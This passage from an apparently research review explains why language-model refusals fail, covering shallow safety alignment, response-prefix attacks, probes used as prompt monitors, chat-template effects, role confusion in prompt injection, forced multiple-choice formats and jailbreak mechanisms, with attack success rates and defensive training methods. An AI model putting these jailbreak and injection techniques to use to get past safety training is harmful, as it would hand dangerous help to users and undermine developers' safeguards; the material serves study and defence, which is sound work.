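Training probably explains why the same kind of reasoning helps some models and not others. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason over safety policies, and reasoning made it refuse more. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 models in these studies learned to reason largely by imitating larger models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that such a model may copy the form of deliberation without its full function, which would fit with how strongly the opening sentence influences it. They note that GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the DeepSeek model they compared it with, so they can't attribute the difference to training alone.

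Further safety training can reduce harmful compliance in one model and increase it in another. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. Harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 41.0% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 26.5% to 71.7% in GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because the new examples displaced the policy reasoning that OpenAI had trained into the model.

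A cleaner test would start with one base model, train one copy to imitate reasoning traces and another to reason over safety policies, then measure each copy's refusal gap at several trace lengths. If the gap widened with length only in the second copy, the type of training would be the better explanation. If it widened equally in both, the amount of reasoning would matter more than these studies suggest.

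## Why do the first words of a response weigh so heavily?

The opening words of a response, like those of a reasoning trace, can strongly influence whether a model refuses. The ordering hypothesis attributes this to timing. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that refusal is decided within the first few tokens of the response. If so, a response that starts to comply will usually continue, even if the request's harmfulness is clearly detectable in the model's activations.

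The way models assign probabilities makes this possible. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x splits into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The second factor can stay close to 1, in which case anything that gets the model past the first token makes the rest of the answer likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use this extreme case in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* to explain what they call shallow safety alignment, in which safety training changes a model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens.

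### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. The chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

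Starting the response with a refusal was enough to make even a base model look safe. Without a prefix, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the test prompts and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the wording. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusing opening more likely while leaving the model's other predictions almost unchanged.

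To see whether training takes this shortcut, the researchers collected a harmful answer to each instruction and compared how the two versions of each model predicted it, token by token. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(k) = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the chat model gives token v at that position, q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the predictions are identical. In both model families, D was much higher at the first few tokens than later. After the first few words of a harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next word much as the base model did.

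Safety training probably doesn't explain all of this early peak. Chat training also changes how a model opens harmless answers, and any two models tend to agree more as they get more context. The same measurement on harmless answers would show how much of the peak is specific to refusal.

Tests with response prefixes give more direct evidence. The researchers started the Llama 2 chat model's responses with the first 5, 10, 20 or 40 tokens of harmful answers. The share of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42.1%, 51.5%, 56.1% and 57.0%, respectively. The first five tokens accounted for most of the increase, as the ordering hypothesis predicts. The cost hypothesis can't explain the increase, because a response prefix doesn't reduce computation. But even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the responses did not count as harmful, so Llama 2 could often still avoid continuing the harmful answer.

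Qi and colleagues also explain why training would change little beyond the opening. People who write example responses don't write refusals that begin with a paragraph of harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, developers score responses that the model generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would earn a low score, so training has little effect on what follows them.

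Shallow alignment could also explain why further training can destroy refusal so quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to the weights, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then designed a training method that protects those tokens. It multiplies the learning signal from each token t by a weight:

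w(t) = 2σ(β(t) · [log P₀(t) − log P(t)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P₀(t) is the token's probability under the original chat model, and P(t) is its probability under the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely, at a rate set by the constant β(t). The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token has become 2.7 times as likely as before, its weight is about 0.24 if it is among the second to fifth tokens and 0.95 if it comes later.

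With this protection, Llama 2 gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Llama 2 also learned slightly less from harmless data, reaching 37.4% on maths problems instead of 41.7%, while Gemma's score did not drop. Holding five tokens nearly fixed preserved most refusals, which is good evidence that those tokens matter. The protection probably doesn't work against response prefixes, because the later tokens were free to change.

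### What a response prefix changes inside the model

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines what happens to a model's activations when someone else writes the start of its response. The study used four open chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A short affirmative prefix reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 100% to 3%, and the other three small models stopped refusing almost entirely. Two larger models resisted a little more. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refused 15% of the time. Kwon checked 48 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses that did not refuse and found harmful content in 45.

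A probe at the last token of the prompt separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. The response prefix comes after that token, so it could not affect the probe's reading. The ordering hypothesis predicts that the probe will still detect harm when the model complies, but this is a weak test because using a response prefix guarantees that result.

With a weaker prefix, the model complied with 29 of 70 harmful prompts and refused the rest. The probe's harm score predicted which prompts the model would refuse somewhat better than chance (0.63 to 0.72, where chance is 0.5), so how strongly the model represented the harm still made some difference to its behaviour. With the full-strength prefix, the model complied with nearly everything, whatever the probe's score.

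Kwon then changed the activations while Qwen2.5-1.5B was continuing from the full-strength prefix, to see where in the response a change could bring refusal back. The table shows the resulting refusal rates, compared with about 3% or less without a change:

| Change | First half of the response | Second half | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the harm direction | 42% | 6% | 41% |
| Adding the difference between refusing and complying states | 74% | No gain | 78% |
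| Cutting attention to the prefix | 24% | 4% | 29% |

The first row uses the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. "The response" here means the prefix and the next 18 tokens, and the first half ends about seven tokens after the prefix. Adding the direction in the second half did little even at double strength, and adding it at a single token where the response begins restored only 9% of refusals. So the early part of the response matters, but no single token determines the outcome. The effect also depended on changing the activations at the prefix. When Kwon changed activations only at the tokens the model had generated, refusal returned at most 3% of the time.

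Some of this effect comes simply from disturbing the model. In related tests over the whole response, the harm direction restored 42 to 48% of refusals, while random vectors of the same size restored 13 to 14% on average.

The second row gives cleaner evidence. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in responses where it refused, subtracted the average from responses where the prefix had made it comply, and added the difference to the activations while the model answered new prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 12% to 18%. Random vectors of the same size restored no refusals. The difference between refusing and complying evidently includes more than the harm direction.

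In the third row, Kwon tested how the prefix keeps its influence by blocking the early generated tokens from attending to it. This brought back some refusals and reduced the share of responses with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

### Ordinary continuation or a defeated safety step?

These results fit two explanations. The prefix might disable a step that would otherwise stop the response, or it might make similar text more likely to follow, as the first half of a recipe makes the second half likely. Kwon tried to distinguish between them by repeating the attention experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety training and so no trained safety step to disable.

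The base model depended on the prefix in the same way. Blocking attention to it reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while removing an equal amount of attention elsewhere left the rate at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. Kwon concludes that the prefix works mainly through ordinary text continuation.

Another result supports this. When the prefix agreed to a harmless task instead, the chat model gave no harmful instructions in response to the same harmful prompts, but it hardly ever refused either. It seems to have continued whatever task the prefix started, so an agreeable tone alone doesn't explain the harmful answers.

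Safety training still made a difference once the model lost access to the prefix. The chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusing words as the base model did. The base-model experiment shows that ordinary continuation can keep a harmful answer going without any safety step. It can't rule out that the chat model has a safety step that the prefix overrides. Kwon leaves open how to interpret the remaining difference.

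The study has a single author, and the full set of interventions covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention reduced harmful content but did not clearly bring back refusals. Models with far more safety training may behave differently. Still, the base-model result held at both sizes Kwon tested, and it does not depend on any special assumption about how safety training works.

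If the ordinary-continuation account is right, the ordering hypothesis needs a slight correction. Information about harm is already present in the model before the first token, so the response does not have to get ahead of a slower safety process. A half-started answer simply influences the next word more than that information does.

### A monitor that reads the prompt

A response prefix can't change the activations at the end of the prompt, so a monitor that reads them will give the same result with or without the prefix. Kwon's probe, which reads these activations, flagged every harmful prompt in the main test and none of the ordinary harmless ones. This result measures only how well the probe separates these two sets of prompts.

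The probe's average score fell from 0.97 on harmful prompts phrased like those in its training data to 0.49 on unsafe prompts phrased differently. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Training it on a wider mix of harmful prompts helped it detect more of them but raised that rate to 64%. The monitor is also immune only to attacks that leave the prompt unchanged, because a jailbreak that rewrites the request changes the activations that the probe reads. Kwon acknowledges that guard models that screen prompts already have the same immunity.

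### Stopping at the end of a sentence

A model may have to reach a convenient point in the text before it can change course. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers studied a jailbreak that disguised the subject of a harmful request, using circuit tracing, which follows how features inside the model influence one another and the next word.

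The model did not identify the subject at first, and it began to comply. It continued for a while after its own words had made the subject plain, and refused only once it had finished a sentence. The researchers attribute the delay to features that promote grammatical and coherent text. These push the model to complete a sentence it has begun, and it has an opportunity to refuse when it starts a new one.

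The model failed in two ways in this example. It first complied because it had not detected the harm, a failure the ordering hypothesis doesn't cover. It then continued because it was in the middle of a sentence, which is close to what the hypothesis describes. One jailbreak on one model can't show how common either failure is, but it does show that a safety-trained model can refuse partway through a response and that grammar can affect when it does.

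### Training refusals that begin mid-response

If models continue harmful answers because training never showed them how to stop, developers can add examples of stopping. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse immediately half of the time, and otherwise to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's original answers, to preserve its behaviour on harmless requests.

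| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefix of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prefix of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated attack (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated attack (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training nearly eliminated the effect of harmful prefixes, although the test prefixes closely resembled those in training. It reduced GCG's success by less, which suggests that this attack doesn't work only by producing a compliant opening. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. On a general helpfulness test, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the extra training.

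At about the same time, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, described the problem as a refusal position bias in the training data. In 99.5% of refusals by the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct, the refusing words came within the first five tokens. The researchers argue that, because of this bias, the model has to refuse or comply based on the request alone, before its own answer has made the harm more obvious, and isn't trained to refuse later in a response.

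Their training loss has two parts:

Loss = −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σ log P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

The first part, which resembles the method of Qi and colleagues, teaches the model to write a refusal after a random number of tokens from a harmful answer. The second part teaches it to write "sorry" at every position in that answer, so a 300-token answer gives the model 300 chances, instead of one, to learn to stop.

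Yuan and colleagues tested each part separately on Llama 3 70B, starting from the base model. These are the average success rates of four attacks that only require sending prompts and two that require access to the model itself:

| Safety training | Prompt-only attacks | Attacks with model access |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | 66.1% | 85.3% |
| With refusals after a harmful prefix | 55.8% | 30.5% |
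| With "sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| With both | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Training the model to refuse after a harmful prefix helped much less against attacks through the prompt. Those attacks became much less successful only once the model practised stopping at every position. Including harmful answers in the training data was not enough by itself either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, used the same safe and harmful responses, but the six attacks still succeeded 60.9% of the time on average, compared with 8.8% for the full method.

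Models trained this way did refuse later. With standard training, more than 80% of refusals began with the refusing word, compared with only about half with the new methods. In one set of jailbreaks, the new model resisted 79 of the 82 prompts that had defeated standard training, but in 41 of those 79 cases it started to write harmful content before it stopped. The researchers counted those 41 cases as successful defences, although the user could still read what the model had already written.

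Any loss in general ability was small. The average score on tests of maths, knowledge and instruction following fell from 81.9 to 81.4 for the model trained from the Llama 3 70B base, and from 89.3 to 87.0 when the method was added to Meta's own chat version. None of these tests measures over-refusal. A model that has learned to write "sorry" at any point in a harmful text might also interrupt a harmless one, such as a crime story or a chemistry lesson.

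Changes to DPO can also make safety training affect tokens later in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the training in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The researchers credit this deeper suppression for the staged models' better resistance to response prefixes, though the comparison alone can't prove that it was the cause. Standard DPO also suppressed these later tokens to some extent, so shallow alignment is a matter of degree.

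### Triggering refusal again during the response

Another approach makes the model reassess the conversation as it writes, without changing its weights. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) does this by inserting, partway through a response, the markers that normally open the model's turn.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at the inserted markers and found that these activations distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones much more clearly than activations at the response's own tokens. The separation improved as the response got longer. Even one token from the marker worked far better than an ordinary token such as a line break.

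This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that refusal forms at the template tokens after a request. It also suggests that, deep into a response, a model can have usable information about harm that is hard to read from the words it is writing. As the harmful text accumulates, the model has more evidence to assess, which addresses the objection that a refusal at the first token has to rely on the request alone.

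The method needs extra forward passes for the inserted tokens, but not many. For example, inserting a five-token marker after every 100 tokens of response would add about 5% to the number of tokens processed. Checking less often would save computation but let more harmful text through between checks.

### Withdrawing response prefixes

Companies that run their own models can also stop customers from supplying the start of a response. Anthropic used to encourage customers to supply it. Its developer guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended prefixes for skipping introductions, keeping a character consistent in role-play and producing structured formats such as JSON, but did not allow them when Claude reasoned at length before answering.

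Anthropic has since withdrawn support for response prefixes from newer models. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.6 as launching without it on 5 February 2026. The 7 October entry for Claude Haiku 5.5 includes a warning that a prefix that worked with Haiku 4.5 can now cause an error. Models without this support reject requests that end with a partial response, according to Anthropic's technical reference.

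The entries give no reason for the withdrawal, and it isn't clear evidence that Anthropic considered prefixes a serious safety problem. Safety is a plausible motive, since Qi and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that attackers could exploit this feature of Claude. But prefixes were also incompatible with extended reasoning, which newer Claude models increasingly use by default. Developers had less need for them too, because Anthropic had made a separate feature for structured output generally available a week before Opus 4.6 launched.

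A user's report on a Google developer forum, *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, describes a tool that could no longer create files with Claude because the tool relied on a response prefix. File creation worked when the user switched to Gemini.

Blocking prefixes stops users from directly setting a model's opening words, but only when a company runs the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can still start its responses however they like. An attacker can also try to get a compliant opening through the prompt, and some automated attacks search for text that makes one more likely. Unlike blocking, the training methods can still work when the model writes the compliant opening itself.

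## How do chat templates and output formats change what a model refuses?

A model may refuse a question in an open conversation but answer the same question in a multiple-choice test. The chat template can affect refusal because its markers separate the user's words from the model's, and because refusal seems to form at the markers that follow the request. The required output format can also affect refusal, since a response limited to a single letter or a fixed set of fields may give the model no way to decline. An output format, like a response prefix, changes how the response must begin without changing what the user wants, so it provides another test of the ordering hypothesis.

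### Refusal at the template tokens

The markers between the user's request and the model's response are the same in every conversation, but the model's activations at those markers depend on the request before them. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call these markers the template region and argue that models rely on it too heavily when they refuse. *ChatBug* (2024) had already described chat templates as a weakness, because models learn a fixed format that users don't have to follow.

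Leong and colleagues tested six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same length and examined attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from earlier positions. When the instruction was harmful, attention from the last token of the prompt tended to shift from the instruction to the template region. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request and on the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

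To test whether refusal depended on the template region, the researchers took the information that heads read from a harmless prompt and substituted it into a harmful one, either at the instruction or at the template. A probe on the last layer gave a compliance score, m, and they measured how far each substitution moved it:

effect = [m(harmful, after substitution) − m(harmful)] / [m(harmless) − m(harmful)]

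An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model is as inclined to comply as it is with the harmless prompt. Substituting only a few heads at the template had a large effect, while substituting even hundreds at the instruction had much less effect in most models. Intervening on the template region while the models wrote their responses also made them comply about as often as established jailbreaks did, or more often.

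These experiments show that information about harm reaches the start of the response mainly through the template tokens. They are weaker evidence that relying on those tokens is a faulty shortcut. The template tokens come after the whole request and can hold a summary of it, so using them could be a good way to decide. Other text in the same position might work as well. *Any-Depth Alignment* gives some reason to think that the markers themselves matter, because inserted markers were a better source of safety signals than generated tokens across several model families, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek.

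### How jailbreaks affect the template region

Leong and colleagues also trained probes to detect harmfulness at each template token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran two kinds of automated jailbreak. When a jailbreak succeeded, the probes classified fewer activations as harmful at every template position. When a jailbreak failed, the harm signal at the last few positions started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an undisguised harmful request.

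The ordering hypothesis predicts that the signal stays strong while the model complies. The signal was weak here, which suggests that the successful jailbreaks hid the harm from the model instead of starting a response before refusal could affect it.

The researchers then tried to make refusal less dependent on the template region. Probes trained there, particularly in the middle layers, could also recognise harmful text in the first 50 tokens of a response. The repair runs such a probe while the model writes and adds the harmfulness direction to the activations whenever the score passes a threshold:

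| Model | Type of jailbreak | Success without repair | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Hand-written prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| | Generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| | Repeated rewriting | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hand-written prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| | Repeated rewriting | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but these figures don't measure how often the repair would interrupt a harmless answer. Leong and colleagues call the repair a proof of concept because it doesn't change the model's weights or whatever shortcut they contain.

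### Changing the template after fine-tuning

The template also affects how well refusal survives further training. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models with one template and tested them with others. It recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use, whereas the usual advice is to use the same template for both.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) found that methods for restoring refusal after harmful fine-tuning can also depend on the template. With one existing method on Qwen2.5, attack success ranged from 6.4% to 66.4% depending on the template the defender used. The paper's own method kept it between 6.6% and 11.1% when the defender used the recommended template, whichever template the attacker had used. Attack success rose again when the defender switched templates, so the method reduces the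 dependence without removing it. A developer who measures refusal with only one template could easily overestimate how safe a fine-tuned model is.

### Text that sounds like another role

Template markers also label text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool such as a web browser, or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a text can override these markers. A model may treat text from a web page as a user's command because it reads like one, a failure the paper calls role confusion.

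To measure it, they wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles and trained probes to identify the role from the activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% that this reasoning was the model's own. The average was 83% without the markers and 85% when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user.

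The result also held for other roles and models. In 200 real conversations run through four models, the probes gave user-written text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text even when the markers labelled it as tool output.

This matters for refusal because models tend to rely on their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues added text that imitated a model's reasoning to harmful requests. The probes rated the imitation as more typical of reasoning (79%) than the model's real reasoning (68%). When another model rewrote the imitation in a different style but kept its argument, the rating fell to 29% and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-rated group to 90% in the highest-rated group. Absurd justifications worked nearly as often as plausible ones.

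The same pattern appeared in agents that read web pages containing a hidden command. Over 1,000 attempts with the same command but different surrounding text, the agent followed the command 2% of the time when the probe rated it least like user text and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like user text.

The probes made these predictions before the model generated anything, so the failure seems to begin while the model processes the prompt. The effect still resembles that of a response prefix, since a model that treats inserted text as its own reasoning continues from a conclusion it did not reach.

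The evidence that role confusion causes the compliance is strong but incomplete. Rewriting a passage changes its style, which could affect the response in other ways, for example by making a compliant continuation more likely. A better test would change the role representation directly while keeping the text fixed. The probes also cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The measurements support the claim that these models don't reliably distinguish privileged text from untrusted text. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reads the paper as confirming a broader claim, that models cannot make this distinction.

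The probe scores depend on a token's position as well as its style. As a system message gets longer, its later tokens score as less and less like system text, and inserting more system markers doesn't change this. A safety instruction near the end of a long system message might therefore carry less authority than its developer intended.

### Answering with a letter

Role confusion depends on text that imitates someone else, but an instruction about the answer's format can suppress refusal without any imitation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers made an open-ended version of each question by removing the options and rewording where necessary. They sampled ten responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B.

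The paper divides the questions for Llama into those it never refused, refused one to five times, and refused six to ten times. Qwen refused so rarely that the paper uses only two groups for it, questions it refused at least once and questions it never refused. Based on the paper's counts, refusals made up 10% of Llama's open-ended responses and 1.3% of Qwen's.

In the multiple-choice format, both models almost always chose a letter, even for the questions they refused most often in open form. They were also about as accurate on those questions as on the others. The correct letter's probability rose steeply (at layers 15 to 18 in Llama) whether or not the model refused the open version, while the refusal token's probability stayed near zero.

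Llama usually refused a set of 154 questions in open form but answered them correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt contained only the question and the options, the refusal token still had a probability of about 0.5. Adding an instruction to respond with just a letter reduced this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75, so the options alone did not cause the switch from refusing to answering. The instruction had the same effect in the system message as in the user's message.

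The researchers then removed the ten attention heads in Llama that contribute most to the answer letters. On questions Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect.

This is thin evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal, though the paper presents it as causal. Probabilities sum to 1, so making the letters less likely must make other tokens more likely. Removing random heads doesn't control for this, because it barely changed the letters' probability. The important heads are also in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter's steep rise, so the experiment doesn't test whether that early rise blocks refusal. Refusal did not return in Qwen, or in Llama when the system message required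 a letter.

### Is choosing a letter harmful compliance?

Compliance is harmful only if it gives the user real help, and the letter of a multiple-choice option gives very little. Choosing one of four equally likely options conveys at most two bits of information, and only to a user who already has the correct answer among the options. An open-ended answer can supply facts and explanations the user didn't have.

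It is also unclear how many WMDP questions a model should refuse. The benchmark is designed to measure hazardous knowledge, and the two models answered most of the open versions. Some of the refusals may have been over-refusals, and in those cases answering the multiple-choice version was the better response. A comparison with harmless questions would show whether the format narrows the refusal gap or makes every kind of refusal less common.

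The safest conclusion is that a high multiple-choice score shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge in conversation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* summarises stronger evidence of a safety problem from Chen and colleagues, who wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful and found more policy violations across 14 models. But the questions had no option to refuse, so the results also don't show whether the models would have declined if given one.

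### Forced answers to harmless questions

If a restrictive format mainly removes the opportunity to decline, it should also reduce refusals of harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 16 open models to classify texts from the point of view of people of different genders, races, religions and disabilities. One wording let the model answer freely, a second told it to answer only with a label, and a third also said it had to choose one.

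The paper concludes that models refuse more often when they can answer freely. The table shows the five models for which the paper gives figures on rating how offensive a text is. The last column is calculated from the paper's overall averages, assuming that the three wordings were equally common.

| Model | Refusals, free answer | Refusals, average of the two restricted wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9% | about 84% |
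| Llama-2-13B | 74.3% | about 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.6% | about 8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52.0% | about 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.7% | about 0% |

Restricting the answer nearly eliminated refusals of a harmless task in the three newer models. It apparently made the two Llama 2 models refuse more, perhaps because a free answer let them discuss a text without labeling it. The method for counting refusals may exaggerate the drop in the newer models, because it counted any response that began with "No," as a refusal, and models are more likely to begin that way when they can write full sentences.

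Forced choice can also suppress other kinds of declining. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites work by Góral and colleagues, who found that chat-trained models tend to pick an answer even when every option is wrong, while base models were more likely to decline. So chat training itself may teach models to prefer an answer in the requested format over no answer, whether or not the subject is dangerous.

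Wording can affect refusal even when it doesn't restrict the answer. An informal experiment tested six models from three families on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, comparing nine short opening phrases with no phrase. Asking for an expert's voice raised compliance by about 40% in Qwen models and 18% in Llama models, relative to their usual rates, but lowered it by 30% in OpenAI's open models. Stressing urgency and speed lowered compliance in all three families. If refusing takes more computation than complying, pressure to answer quickly should raise compliance, provided it makes models compute less. The experiment didn't measure how much the models reasoned, and only the increase from the expert phrase was statistically reliable across models.

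### Formats that rule out a refusal

An instruction to answer with a letter makes refusal unlikely, but the model can still ignore it. Structured-output software can make refusal impossible. Developers use it when another program has to read the response, for example as a form with named fields. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest:

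P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), summed over the permitted tokens u

Suppose the word "I", which would begin a refusal, has a probability of 0.90, and the letters A to D have a combined probability of 0.04. If the software permits only those four letters, it multiplies their probabilities by 25, and one of them always appears. The restriction doesn't change the forward pass, and without it the model would have refused at least 90% of the time. A test that recorded only the output would show complete compliance.

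Developers can leave room for refusals in a fixed output format by including a way to decline, such as a refusal field or an extra option in a list. The model also needs training or instructions to use it, because a permitted token can still be very unlikely. A free-text field is less restrictive than a list of letters because the model can write a refusal in it, but the program that reads the output may mistake that refusal for an ordinary answer.

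### Does the letter get ahead of the refusal?

In the multiple-choice format, Llama's refusal signal was already weak before the letter's probability rose. At layer 11, activations on questions the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.035 to 0.038 in that format, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. The measurements come from the marker that ends the user's turn, several tokens before the response begins. They are some evidence against the explanation in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, in which a fast process chooses a letter before a slower one can produce a refusal. That explanation would make multiple-choice questions a good example of the ordering hypothesis.

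The refusal signal therefore seems never to have formed, at least in Llama. The results for Qwen were in the same direction but much weaker. A more likely explanation is that the instruction makes a letter the expected continuation, so a refusal written as a sentence would break the format. This also explains why refusals of harmless tasks fell, since those tasks contain no harm to detect.

A low similarity with the refusal direction doesn't show whether the model still detects the harm. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so researchers could run a harmfulness probe on both versions of each question. If the probe gave the same score for both, the format would be affecting only the step from detecting harm to refusing. A lower score would mean the format was also making the harm harder to detect.

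Adding a fifth option, such as "E: decline to answer", would separate the two explanations more directly, because the model could refuse with one token and still follow the single-letter format. If models chose E for the questions they refuse in open form but seldom for harmless ones, the original format had left them no acceptable way to refuse. If they kept choosing the correct answer, the result would fit the idea that models select an answer before refusal takes effect, although a general tendency to avoid such options could produce the same result.

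## What else could explain why jailbreaks work?

Some jailbreaks succeed without fixing the model's opening words or reducing its computation, so the hypotheses about computation and ordering can't explain them all. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons jailbreaks work as insufficiently understood, and Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) treat them as an open question in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*. The main alternative explanations are conflicts and gaps in training, reduced recognition of harm, overloaded processing capacity, and different mechanisms for different attacks.

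### Conflicts and gaps in training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that later work often builds on. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and some prompts are worded so that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction or writing an improbable continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation, which occurs when a model understands a kind of prompt that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a model may have learned from web pages to read an unusual text encoding without learning to refuse requests written in it.

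The researchers tested for competing objectives by comparing jailbreaks with near-copies that lacked the conflict. With GPT-4, a prompt that banned typical refusal wording succeeded on 8 of 32 harmful requests (25%). A version that reversed the rules to encourage such wording succeeded on none. The two versions were similar in length and complexity, so the difference probably came from the instructions themselves, though the sample was small.

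This explanation overlaps with the ordering hypothesis, because Wei and colleagues also argue that a model tends to keep complying once it has started. But competing objectives can weaken refusal even when nothing determines the opening words of the response. If this explanation is right, refusal should return when the model can decline without breaking an instruction, for example when a multiple-choice question includes a "decline to answer" option.

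If mismatched generalisation explains jailbreaks, an unusual format should work only on models that can read it. GPT-4 complied with 34% of encoded requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 3%, mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read them. Safety training should also stop only the attacks it covers. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack in the study, but at least one other attack succeeded for each harmful request.

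Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve either problem, because larger models have the same conflicting goals and gain new abilities that safety training may miss. Both explanations are about training and don't specify what changes inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds.

### Do jailbreaks make requests seem less harmful?

A jailbreak might work by weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for this in seven open chat models. For each effective type of jailbreak, they calculated how it changed the activations at the last token of the instruction, averaged over many requests:

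v = mean of [h(request with jailbreak) − h(request alone)]

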